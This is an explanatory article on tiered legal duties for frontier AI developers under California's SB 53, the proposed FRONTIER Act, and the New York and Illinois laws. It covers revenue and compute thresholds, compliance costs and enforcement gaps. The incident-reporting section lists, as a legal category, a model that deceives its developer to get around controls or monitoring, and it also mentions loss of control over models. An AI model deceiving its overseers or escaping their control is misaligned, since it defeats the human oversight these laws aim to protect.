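# Lighter legal duties for smaller AI developers: reporting without mandatory evaluation

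## What does it mean to regulate in tiers?

Tiered regulation sorts the companies or products under a law into classes and gives each class its own duties. Bank supervisors and labour inspectors have worked this way for decades, and legislators now apply the method to developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Usually, a small developer must publish basic facts about its model and report serious accidents, while a large one must also write down how it will prevent a catastrophe and, under some proposals, let outsiders check its work.

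California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is a simple example. Suppose two companies each train a model with a little over 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Last year, counting affiliates, one had gross revenue of $490 million and the other $510 million, which puts them on either side of the law's $500 million threshold. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation, each company must publish a short report when it releases its model, listing the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Both must notify the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over the model that injures someone. Neither may mislead the public about catastrophic risk, which the statute defines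 as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

The $510 million company must do much more. It must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and review it every year. Its release report must summarise its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part. It must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. Only this company can face the statute's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Yet the two companies' models may be identical, and because affiliates' revenue counts, the $20 million difference between them could come from a business that has nothing to do with AI.

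### Tiers, thresholds and exemptions

A tier is a class of developers or models that has its own set of duties. The $490 million company is in California's lower tier, which has fewer duties, and the $510 million company is in the upper tier. A threshold is the level of revenue, spending, headcount or training compute at which a developer or model changes tier. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In the US laws and bills on this subject, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning. A developer that has neither trained nor started training a frontier model falls outside both California tiers and is exempt.

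A regulator can go easier on a small firm in at least five ways, which differ in what the regulator gives up. A full exemption removes the firm from the regulator's view. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the US Fair Labor Standards Act, under which businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping. A lower tier keeps the firm in view but drops some duties entirely, as California does with the framework requirement.

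A law can also keep a duty and shorten it. California's release report comes in a long version and a short one, and the bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes the short one as "less stringent". A later deadline leaves the duty whole and postpones it. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give a developer that newly grows into a higher tier 90 days to publish its framework. (The bill is some way from being law: Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that its sponsor hoped for a committee hearing in November.)

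Finally, a law can keep the duty the same but set a smaller fine for breaking it. California's penalty clause names only large developers, so smaller ones face no fine under it. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would set the same maximum, $1 million per violation per day, for any frontier developer that breaks its transparency and reporting rules. California's statute uses all five concessions except the later deadline, so a phrase like "lighter rules for small developers" is vague unless it specifies which concession is meant.

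### The Regulatory Flexibility Act

US federal agencies have had to consider most of these options since the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980. An agency that proposes a rule must publish an analysis of its effect on "small entities". The text from the SBA Office of Advocacy, *Regulatory Flexibility Act*, the small-business advocate inside the federal government, defines these as small businesses, small non-profits and local governments with fewer than 50,000 people. The analysis must discuss alternatives that would serve the same objectives at less cost to them. Section 603 of title 5, in the United States Code's *Initial regulatory flexibility analysis* (2024), lists four kinds:

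- different requirements or timetables that take account of a small entity's resources;
- clearer, consolidated or simpler requirements;
- performance standards, which fix a result and leave the method open, in place of design standards;
- exemption from all or part of the rule.

Smaller fines are missing, though the list is only of examples.

The agency has to consider these alternatives but does not have to adopt any of them. According to *Regulatory Flexibility Act*, an entry in the sourcebook of the Administrative Conference of the United States, courts treat the analysis as a purely procedural requirement. An agency head can also skip the analysis by certifying that the rule will not have a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities.

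The 1980 act binds only federal agencies, so it did not apply to California's legislature and does not apply to Congress when Congress writes a tier into a statute. It would apply to the regulations that the FRONTIER Act requires the Commerce Department to issue. But an official could probably avoid the analysis by certifying that the regulations would not significantly affect a substantial number of small entities, because few small entities train models on this scale.

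In the act's findings, Congress complained that agencies had applied rules designed for large organisations to small ones that may not have caused the problem. That complaint is fair for many kinds of paperwork, but it is disputed for frontier AI, because a firm with modest revenue can own a model as capable as a much larger firm's.

### The ladder of duties

How much is lost in a lower tier depends on which duties it leaves out. Frontier AI laws draw on six duties, which run roughly from least to most demanding.

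| Duty | What it is | Who produces the information | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Public document about a newly released model: uses, restrictions and, in the upper tier, risk assessments | The developer | Nobody before publication; the Attorney General can act on false statements |
| Incident report | Notice to the authorities that something serious has happened, such as stolen model weights or loss of control | The developer | The agency that receives it |
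| Frontier AI framework | The developer's written rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk | The developer | The public can read it; the Attorney General can sue over breaches |
| Evaluation | Tests to find out whether a model has dangerous capabilities or behaviours | The developer, or testers it brings in | Often nobody, unless an outsider repeats or reviews the tests |
| Compliance audit | Outside check that the developer follows its own framework | An auditor whom the developer hires | The authorities that receive the audit report |
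| Adequacy assessment | Outside judgement on whether the framework and safeguards are good enough | A licensed verification organisation | The agency that grants the licence |

The order is only approximate, because a thorough set of biological-weapons tests may well cost more than an audit of whether a company followed its procedures.

A transparency report costs little to produce because the developer already has the information it requires. A developer can state a release date or list supported languages without running an experiment. Bommasani and colleagues argue more generally that companies already produce much of this kind of information for their own operations, so sharing it adds little cost.

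Incident reporting is also a light burden because it requires work only when something goes wrong, and the authorities can ask for more documentation as the severity rises. But the same paper warns that mandatory reporting systems can have low compliance, and cites the reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. It adds that a firm must be equipped to notice the event. A developer that does not monitor its model for loss of control can truthfully report that it has seen none.

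The framework is the lightest duty that requires a developer to make decisions. The developer has to decide which capabilities would count as dangerous, how it will look for them, and what it will do if it finds one. California leaves these decisions to the developer, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements.

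Evaluation differs from reporting because it produces new knowledge instead of passing on what a developer already knows. Training logs don't show whether a model can give a novice useful help with a pathogen, for example, so someone has to test it. Neither California's statute nor the FRONTIER Act separately requires particular tests. Instead, a large developer must describe in its framework how it assesses its models for dangerous capabilities, and then do what it described. A legislature that exempts small developers from the framework therefore also exempts them from evaluation, whether or not it means to. Some small developers will surely test their models anyway, but no provision requires them to.

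A compliance auditor checks whether a developer did what it promised, so a developer that faithfully follows a weak framework passes. The FRONTIER Act would require this audit every year. Neither the auditor nor the developer could hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the findings.

An adequacy assessor has to judge the promise itself. Under the bill, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. That is far harder to judge than whether someone followed a procedure, and it isn't clear that anyone yet knows how to do it well. The bill would assign the job to federally licensed organisations, which would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

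The FRONTIER Act divides these duties among three tiers of developer: base, large and very large. Every frontier developer would owe the transparency and incident reports. A large developer would also owe the framework and the compliance audit, and a very large one would owe the adequacy assessment as well. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, confirms that the duties accumulate.

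### Measuring the model or measuring the firm

Lawmakers still have to decide what to measure. Model-based thresholds, such as training compute, are tied to the model that might cause harm. Firm-based thresholds, such as revenue, spending or headcount, better indicate which developers can afford to comply. The choice determines safety coverage, which is the share of the relevant risk that comes from models and developers subject to a given duty.

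Bommasani and colleagues describe a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whatever exceeds it. Such rules are common because they spare some firms a burden that might stop them from innovating, and because they let officials focus on fewer firms. US law, for example, requires closer supervision by the Federal Reserve for banks with $250 billion or more in assets.

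Thresholds have two general drawbacks. Most risks rise continuously, but a threshold cuts at one point, so two nearly identical cases can land on opposite sides. A threshold must also be based on something measurable, even when nobody can fully measure the underlying risk.

The choice also depends on when the number becomes available and whether outsiders can verify it. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but it learns a model's capabilities only after training and the number of users only after release. A law cannot sensibly require a company to take care over training data if the company learns only after deployment that the law covers it. On verification, the report cites an earlier AI rule in New York under which companies decided for themselves whether they were covered, and compliance was largely absent.

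Training compute does fairly well on these tests. Accepted methods exist for counting it, and the operators of computing facilities may be able to confirm it. It does worse as a proxy for danger, because it ignores how widely people use a model and because better algorithms extract more capability from the same number of operations. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute should not be the only criterion and works best as a first filter, a low-effort way to find the developers that merit a closer look.

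The report is more critical of firm-based thresholds. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a small organisation can build an influential and potentially risky model, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were themselves small by headcount when the report came out in June 2025. A size test can also cover a huge company from another industry that is only trying out AI. The report therefore cautions against customary measures of company size that ignore how the AI industry works.

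Three months later California enacted a revenue threshold anyway, but applied it only to developers whose training compute also passes a threshold. The compute threshold answers half of the objection, because a supermarket chain that experiments with chatbots never trains a frontier model and so is not covered, whatever its revenue. It does not address the other half, that a small firm may have a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act answers the objection somewhat better because it counts spending on AI development as well as revenue, and spending is a better indicator of what a laboratory is building.

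The paper describes thresholds based on risk evaluation results or a model's observed impact as more promising, because they are closer to what matters for safety policy. But a legislature that exempts small developers from evaluation cannot use evaluation results to decide which developers to exempt, unless somebody else runs the tests.

A law with several thresholds can move a developer to the upper tier for crossing any one of them, or only for crossing them all. If it requires all of them, each added threshold shrinks the upper tier. California and the FRONTIER Act both require all of them. To count as large under the House bill, a frontier developer would need at least $1 billion in AI development spending and more than $50 million in revenue over the previous three years. A laboratory that had spent $2 billion on its models and sold almost nothing would stay in the base tier.

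## Why ask less of small developers?

The main economic argument for a lower tier is that much of the cost of obeying a rule is the same for every firm. A company has to read the law, work out what it requires and set up the paperwork whether it sells $5 million or $5 billion worth of products a year. The larger company spreads that cost over a thousand times more sales. For most regulation this is a good argument, but it is much weaker for catastrophic risks from AI, because the benefit of regulating a developer may have little to do with its sales.

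### The fixed-cost rule

C. Steven Bradford, in *Does Size Matter?* (2004), illustrates the argument with a hypothetical regulation. A federal agency orders manufacturers to limit how high their basketball shoes let players jump, to reduce landing injuries. Learning the rule and redesigning the shoes costs each manufacturer about the same, however many shoes it makes. The extra material in the redesigned shoes is a variable cost, because it rises with the number of shoes made.

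Suppose complying costs a firm a fixed amount F, plus a dollars for each dollar of output. Suppose also that regulating the firm brings society a benefit of B dollars for each dollar of output. Regulating a firm with output S is then worthwhile if

B × S > F + a × S

Write b for B − a, the net benefit per dollar of output after variable costs. As long as b is positive, the condition becomes

S > F / b

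If F is $2 million and b is one cent, the threshold is $200 million. Regulating a firm with $100 million of output would bring a net benefit of $1 million before fixed costs, which doesn't cover the $2 million. At $500 million of output the benefit is $5 million, so society gains $3 million. (These numbers are only illustrative. With the same b, California's $500 million threshold would fit a fixed cost of $5 million.)

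The calculation applies to each duty separately. If a release report costs $50,000 to prepare and brings a tenth of a cent of benefit per dollar of output, the threshold for that duty is $50 million of output. So the rule can justify exempting small firms from expensive duties while still requiring them to meet cheap ones.

There is decent evidence that complying with regulation has fixed costs. Bradford cites an estimate by economists Crain and Hopkins that US firms with fewer than 20 employees spent $6,975 per employee on complying with federal regulations in 2000, about 60% more than larger firms. He warns that surveys of compliance costs are unreliable because firms have a political incentive to exaggerate. Existing exemptions, by contrast, make small firms' costs look lower because those firms have fewer duties. But studies using several methods mostly agree that complying costs more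 per unit in small firms.

Small developers could share a high fixed cost instead of being exempted from it. Small employers in the US can buy standardised pension plans from outside firms, which spread the cost of designing a plan over all their clients. A template framework or a shared set of tests could do the same for AI developers. *Regulation and small business*, a survey published by the Australian Treasury, favours this kind of approach. It concludes that making compliance easier will typically increase the net benefits of regulation, partly because more firms then comply.

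### When harm does not grow with sales

The fixed-cost rule assumes that the benefits of regulation rise with a company's size. Bradford thinks this holds for almost all government regulation, and his examples are convincing. A minimum wage law does more good at an employer with a thousand workers than at one with five. Disclosure rules protect more money when a company sells more securities.

A catastrophe caused by an AI model doesn't fit this pattern. A terrorist needs only one account to get help with a biological weapon, and a thief needs to steal a model's weights only once. If the harm is a single large event whose size doesn't depend on the developer's sales, regulating the developer is worthwhile when

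Δp × H > F

where Δp is the amount by which regulation lowers the probability of the disaster and H is the harm the disaster would do. Take H to be $1 billion, the level of property damage at which California's definition of catastrophic risk begins, and keep F at $2 million. The regulation then has to lower the probability of disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points, for example from 1% to just under 0.8%. For a $10 billion disaster the required fall is 0.02 points.

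This condition doesn't depend on the developer's sales, but it isn't necessarily easy to meet. If $2 million is a yearly cost, a fall of 0.2 percentage points means preventing one billion-dollar disaster for every 500 years that a single developer operates under regulation. Someone who thinks written frameworks barely change how developers behave could reasonably conclude that no developer should have to write one. Someone who expects far worse disasters would require one from every frontier developer, but neither view is a reason to use a revenue threshold.

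Real models probably cause both kinds of harm. Fraud and bad medical advice grow with the number of users, while a catastrophe may not. Adding the two benefits together gives a threshold of

S > (F − Δp × H) / b

If regulation lowers the probability of a $1 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, that reduction is worth $1 million, and the threshold in the earlier example falls from $200 million to $100 million. If it lowers the probability by 0.2 points, the threshold falls to zero. A revenue threshold therefore makes sense only if the benefit from reducing disaster risk is less than the duty's cost.

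Small firms are also more worrying in one respect, because lawsuits deter them less. A company worth $100 million can pay at most a tenth of the damages from a $1 billion disaster, so it stands to lose less than a company that could pay in full. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, points out that economists commonly cite this weakness of liability to justify regulating firms before harm occurs. Legislators nevertheless often exempt small firms from such regulation.

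### How firms respond to a threshold

The calculation so far treats each firm's size as fixed. Economists who study tiering have mostly examined what happens when firms can change their size or when business moves between them.

*The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (Brock and Evans, 1985) presents one of the early formal models of rules that vary with firm size. A regulator taxes firms to discourage harm such as pollution, and collecting the tax creates administrative costs for both the firms and the regulator. Firms differ in size because some have better access to a scarce resource, which the paper takes to be managerial talent. Brock and Evans show that when larger firms can comply more cheaply per unit, tiered rules can be Pareto-superior to uniform ones (at least one party gains and nobody loses), but only under certain circumstances.

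Kaplow, an economist and lawyer at Harvard, objects that the 1985 model differs from how governments usually regulate. The regulator in that model uses taxes and can see each firm's type. In Kaplow's own model, the regulator can see only how much a firm produces, not how efficient it is, and orders every firm above a certain output to adopt a cleaner but more expensive way of working. Regulated output still does some harm, though less per unit than unregulated output.

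In Kaplow's main case, the most efficient firms stay above the threshold and comply. Less efficient firms bunch exactly at the threshold, including some that would have produced more if the rule had covered everyone. The least efficient firms stay below it, and some are in business only because they are exempt. The exemption therefore moves some production to firms that do more harm per unit. Kaplow cites US evidence that production shifted to small plants, which inspectors rarely visited, and that this contributed to worse air quality.

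A firm that shrinks to escape regulation can reduce total harm if the cut in output outweighs the extra harm from each unit. Suppose a firm would produce 100 units under regulation, each doing $2 of harm, but cuts output to 60 units to become exempt. Total harm falls from $200 to $180 if each unregulated unit does $3 of harm, but rises to $300 if each does $5.

Kaplow also finds that higher compliance costs don't necessarily justify a higher threshold. If a firm is undecided between complying and shrinking below the threshold, the compliance costs it would save by shrinking equal the profit it would lose. These cancel out in the total effect on society, leaving only the change in harm. Compliance costs still matter indirectly, because they determine which firm is undecided. But if unregulated production is harmful enough, it can be best to exempt no firms, however expensive compliance is.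 Under the F/b rule, by contrast, a higher fixed cost always raises the threshold, because that rule leaves out how firms react.

Kaplow's model assumes that harm is proportional to output, so it needs care when applied to AI. A laboratory could turn away customers to keep its revenue at $490 million and still own the same AI system. Everyday misuse might fall a little, but the chance that somebody steals the weights would not. The one benefit of shrinking in Kaplow's model, less harmful output, therefore mostly disappears for catastrophic risk, while the bad effect of losing the regulation remains.

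Business can also move to smaller firms without any firm shrinking. Neil Chilson notes in *More on SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the California bill written shortly before it passed, that thresholds in general can favour large buyers who outsource a regulated activity to smaller, exempt firms. California counts the revenue of affiliates, so a large company gains nothing by setting up a small subsidiary to train its model, but it could still buy from an independent laboratory with $400 million in revenue. Whether a company would do so depends on how much the exemption is worth.

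An Australian government study from the late 1990s, *Reducing the Regulatory Burden*, uses a numerical example to show that a lighter rule for small firms can either raise or lower the net benefit of regulation. Small firms begin with 30% of an industry's output. Under a uniform rule, each unit they produce brings $10 of benefit from regulation but costs $11 in compliance, while each unit from large firms brings $12 of benefit and costs $4. A lighter rule cuts the small firms' compliance cost to $6 and the benefit to $7. If their share of output then grows to 35%, the net benefit across the industry rises from $4.48 to $4.68 per unit. If their share grows to 40%, it falls to $4.43, because too much production has moved away from large firms, where regulation brings the most benefit. In a third version, the duties on small firms are so light that they bring only $1 of benefit per unit, and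 the industry's net benefit drops to $3.53 even though small firms' compliance cost falls to $3.

Economies of scale in compliance do not justify tiering by themselves, according to the study. Tiering works best where small and large firms serve different customers, as hairdressers and banks do, or where a uniform rule would leave one or a few firms able to overcharge. In both cases, the lighter rule must also preserve most of the benefit of regulation. Frontier developers probably do not serve different customers, since a business that uses one general-purpose model can often switch to another. The argument about overcharging is more plausible, because so few companies train such models.

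### The cost of complying with a frontier AI law

People on both sides have made confident claims about how large F is for a frontier developer, but without giving a figure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), a paper on how governments could govern AI by controlling computing power, asserts that compliance costs "would be a small fraction of the overall cost of development". Chilson calls compliance programmes on the scale of California's bill expensive, and thinks their costs outweigh their benefits for companies of every size.

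Suppose an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million. The whole project would cost more, because that figure leaves out salaries, data and the experiments that come before the final run. A fixed compliance cost of $2 million would be about 1.4% of the computing bill. Compliance would have to cost $14 million to reach 10%.

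Given these numbers, Belfield is probably right about the cheaper duties. A company that can spend $140 million on a training run can afford to have someone write a release report. An outside adequacy assessment twice a year could cost much more, and a few million dollars may be too low an estimate for such duties.

Belfield expects low costs because developers already assess risks when they plan a large training run, which is much the same reason Bommasani and colleagues give. This is reasonable, but as Bradford observes, a rule brings no benefit if every firm already does what it requires. A developer that already tests its models carefully has a low F and a low Δp. A small laboratory that has never tested for biological-weapons capabilities has a high F because it has to build the whole process, and it may have a much higher Δp for the same reason. A high compliance cost can therefore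 be a sign that the duty is needed.

Small developers are short of staff as well as money. Large companies can hire compliance specialists, but the person who runs a small business often has to fill in the forms too. In a laboratory of 60 people, the few researchers who understand the model well enough to write a safety framework may also be training its successor. A grant or tax credit would not fix this shortage, but a later deadline might help.

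The burden also depends on whether the compute threshold moves. Belfield expects frontier training runs to cost billions and eventually tens of billions of dollars, which no start-up could afford. He also expects governments to raise the threshold over time so that it covers only a few systems. If both happen, a lower tier will have hardly any small developers to help. But if the threshold stays at 10^26 operations while computing gets cheaper, smaller companies will start to cross it. At a tenth of the price, the same run would cost $14 million, and a $2 million compliance bill would be 14% of that. The case for relief would then be much stronger than today, but there would also be many more developers with powerful models and light duties.

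### Competition, regulators' time and votes

Fixed costs can also reduce competition by driving some small firms out of the market or keeping them from entering it. Chilson accepts this as a practical argument for California's lower tier, which could keep the law from becoming a "moat" around established companies and encourage newcomers to attempt very large training runs.

The Australian study is more sceptical about how often this happens. A market with a few large firms can still be competitive, and a government that wants to protect competition can use competition law instead. For frontier AI, the cost of computing is a far higher barrier than a $2 million compliance bill. An investor who would fund a $140 million training run would probably also fund a $142 million one. An expensive duty that could delay a release by several months is a more serious concern, because a small laboratory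 may have only one product and limited cash.

A threshold can also harm competition by making growth costly. A company that passes $500 million in revenue takes on all the upper-tier duties at once, and Chilson warns that such jumps in duties can reduce the number of challengers that grow to compete with the largest firms. Economists have measured this effect under French labour law and elsewhere. The added cost under California's law looks fairly small, since $2 million is 0.4% of $500 million. Few companies would turn down customers to save that much, unless they also feared the fines or the loss of secrecy.

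Chilson also worries that the revenue threshold discourages large companies outside the AI industry from training their own models, and cites a count of about 9,100 US companies with sales above $500 million in 2024. But he concedes that nearly all of them would license a model anyway, because training one is expensive and difficult.

Limited regulatory staff is a weaker reason for tiering in AI than in most industries. An inspection has fixed costs for the regulator as well as the firm, so inspecting large firms covers more of an industry's output for the same effort. A food-safety agency with thousands of restaurants has to choose which to inspect. An agency that supervises frontier developers has far fewer companies to oversee, and Belfield thinks even international oversight could concentrate on the five to ten largest. Tiering also uses up some of the time it saves, because officials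 have to check each company's tier. Still, reading a technical framework properly takes rare expertise, and an office with two or three qualified people might reasonably start with the largest developers.

The remaining reason is political. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 after California's governor vetoed his more demanding bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Chilson attributes SB 53's revenue threshold to Wiener's coalition-building rather than to a principled view of risk. A lower tier removes a group of potential opponents and lets supporters answer the accusation that they are crushing start-ups.

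Bargaining over thresholds, however, invites lobbying. Companies just above a proposed threshold have a strong incentive to lobby for a higher one. According to the Australian study, firms can be expected to keep spending on this until another dollar of lobbying brings in less than a dollar of expected profit. Large companies whose smaller rivals would be exempt have reason to want a lower threshold. Legislators can't easily resist either side if nobody has good data on what the duties achieve.

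### Is revenue a guide to risk?

Chilson mainly objects that the exemption contradicts the purpose of the law. California wanted to reduce catastrophic risks from the capabilities of large models, and those capabilities do not depend on the developer's income. As he puts it, "A 10^26‑FLOP model doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it." (FLOP, for floating-point operations, is the usual unit of training compute.) Chilson thinks the risks are small and opposes the requirements for everyone, but he argues that legislators who do believe in the risks have no good reason to exempt small companies from the duties meant to reduce them.

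One argument for asking less of small developers is that a company with less revenue has fewer users, so its model can do less damage. This is right for harms that grow with use, for which revenue is a tolerable proxy. But the argument fails when a single user is enough to cause a disaster, or when a developer publishes its model's weights for anyone to download, since the model can then reach millions of people while earning nothing. It also doesn't apply to a model that escapes human control inside the laboratory before it has any customers.

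Another reply is that small developers have less capable models. The California legislature seems to have believed something like this. According to Chilson, it conceded in its findings that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be necessary. But California's compute threshold already screens out most weak models before revenue is considered. And if a certain level of biological knowledge is dangerous, a model that reaches it a year after the leader is still dangerous, unless society has used the year to prepare. Whether small developers lag, and by how much, depends on which models exist.

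The most convincing reply is the one from political feasibility, though it doesn't show that Chilson is wrong about risk. If the choice is between a law with a revenue exemption and no law, a legislator who worries about catastrophes should usually take the law. Most of the largest developers will have to meet the full duties, and the small ones will at least have to report. Kaplow's model gives this some support, because regulation with a well-chosen exemption always does better in it than no regulation. But that result depends on large firms cutting their harmful output, so it only partly applies to AI.

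This defence also implies that the exemption should shrink when the politics allow it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers choose a threshold to achieve the outcome they want, then revise the number or replace the measure as conditions change. A threshold chosen to win votes is not tied to an outcome in this way, and legislators could not tell from the technology when the number had become too high. Chilson advises companies below California's line to plan as though the exemption will narrow or vanish once there is the political will.

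## What do California, New York and Illinois require of smaller frontier developers?

In all three states, a developer that trains a frontier model but had revenue of $500 million or less in the previous year has only a few duties. It must publish basic facts about each model it releases, report critical safety incidents, and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois also forbid it to punish safety staff who report dangers. But none of the three statutes sets a fine for a smaller developer that ignores these duties.

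The three laws are alike because New York and Illinois largely copied California's. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes all three as using the same core template. Each sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations and its revenue threshold at $500 million, including affiliates' revenue. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027.

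The threshold is based on revenue in the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing company moves to the higher tier late. A company that earns $200 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 stays in the lower tier until January 2028.

### What every frontier developer owes in California

A company enters California's lower tier as soon as it starts training a frontier model. The statute's text in AGORA covers anyone who has "initiated the training" of such a model and intends to use enough computing power to qualify. The whistleblower rules and the ban on misleading statements can therefore apply before the company has a product.

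It is less clear whether a start-up becomes a frontier developer by fine-tuning another company's frontier model. The count of operations includes the original training run and any fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On one reading, the original run's operations count toward the start-up's total, so a few days of cheap training would make it a frontier developer. The legislators probably didn't intend this, since they wanted to spare small companies, but the text doesn't rule it out.

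The transparency report is due when a developer makes a new or substantially modified frontier model available to a third party. Its seven items are the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces (such as text or images), its intended uses, and any restrictions on its use.

All of this would fit on half a page, and a developer that already includes it in a model card has complied. None of the items concerns risk, so if a small laboratory finds in testing that its model gives novices useful help with a pathogen, the report need not mention the result. Omitting it probably would not break the law, but claiming that the model poses no such danger could.

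A smaller developer also has some freedom to decide when a report is due, because the statute doesn't define a "substantially modified" model. A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a model qualifies, but a smaller one has no framework and doesn't have to write its criteria down. A smaller developer that uses a model only inside the company doesn't have to produce a transparency report for it.

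Incident reporting covers less than its name suggests. California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

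Developers do not have to report a theft of model weights unless it has hurt someone. An earlier version of the bill, described in July by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), would have covered any unauthorised access to the weights. The legislature later limited several categories to events that cause harm, and the committee's September analysis lists this among many changes made in response to the bill's opponents. This is a serious loss, because officials would most want to hear about stolen weights before anyone uses them.

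The deception category is the only one that needs no harm, but only large developers must publish a plan for identifying such incidents.

Besides filing the 15-day report with the Office of Emergency Services, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 15-day report is short and covers the date, a plain description of the event, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The public cannot obtain the report through a records request, but from 2027 the office must give the legislature and governor a yearly summary that combines the reports and leaves out names.

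The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not use contracts or retaliation to stop them from telling the Attorney General, federal authorities or their own managers about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It must also notify these employees of their rights. Unlike the rest of the act, these rules apply to risks from any general-purpose model the company develops, including models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

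The definition of a protected employee may suit a large company better than a small one. In a laboratory of 60 people, the engineer who notices a danger may have no formal responsibility for safety. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation of the law, but a model can be dangerous even if no one has broken a law. Outside testers have even less protection, because the September amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower rules. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that this change excludes red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) and auditors.

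### What only large developers owe in California

A large developer must publish and follow a framework that covers ten topics, including the capability levels the developer treats as dangerous, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, its use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased weights. It must publish any material change to the framework within 30 days and justify it.

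The developer's transparency reports summarize the risk assessments made under this framework. The developer also sends the state summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. It must not make misleading statements about whether it follows its framework.

Large developers must also have an internal channel where safety staff can report concerns anonymously. Anyone who does so gets a monthly update on the investigation, and directors see the reports at least quarterly.

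The statute prescribes no tests even for these companies, and requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" assessing dangerous capabilities. Suppose one large developer promises to have outside virologists test every model before release, while another promises that two employees will review published benchmark scores. Each complies by doing what it promised. If both skip a step, the state can fine either of them, even though the first has broken a much more valuable promise, so a cautious lawyer might well advise both companies to promise less.

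Public scrutiny limits this somewhat, because anyone can compare the two frameworks. A framework that omits any of the ten topics also does not comply. Anthropic, which supported the bill, argued in a letter to the committee that without such a law, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. It also said the requirements would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did. If so, the upper tier mainly stops well-known laboratories from abandoning existing practices.

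### Can a state fine a smaller developer?

Only large developers face SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million per violation, even when the duty they breach also applies to smaller developers. They can be penalized for failing to publish or send a required document, misleading the public, failing to report an incident or not following their own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

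Employees have better means of enforcement than the state does. The whistleblower rules let a safety researcher sue an employer of any size for retaliation, and a court can award attorney's fees or order temporary relief. Once the researcher shows that reporting the danger probably contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. A smaller developer that fires someone for reporting a critical incident therefore risks an expensive lawsuit, although it faces no fine under the act for hiding the incident from the state.

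The Attorney General might be able to enforce the duty through a broader law, such as one against unfair business practices, because SB 53 leaves obligations under other laws in place. But that would require a novel legal argument, which makes the duty weaker than one backed by a fine.

The gap may have begun as a drafting accident. In July 2025 the bill placed duties only on "large developers", so a penalty for large developers covered everyone with a duty. The legislature added the lower tier in the September 5 amendments but kept the bill's title, "Artificial intelligence models: large developers". The Senate approved the final version eight days later, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). An accident is a less convincing explanation for New York and Illinois, which adopted the same limit after having months to examine California's text.

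### How the revenue threshold entered SB 53

SB 1047, the 2024 bill that SB 53 replaced, would have applied to developers regardless of their revenue. It covered models that took 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it focused only on the largest and most expensive models and warning that smaller, specialised ones might be equally or more dangerous.

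SB 53 as amended on July 8, 2025 defined a "large developer" by training compute alone. Anyone who had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or had started to, had to meet every duty in the bill. The bill also let the Attorney General update the definition. If the Attorney General found that developers with fewer resources, or well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, he had to propose a way to manage that risk, but he could not add those developers to the definition without a further law.

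A week later, the Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to avoid "over-burdening smaller startups", according to the July analysis. The same amendments would have required annual compliance audits, but not until 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

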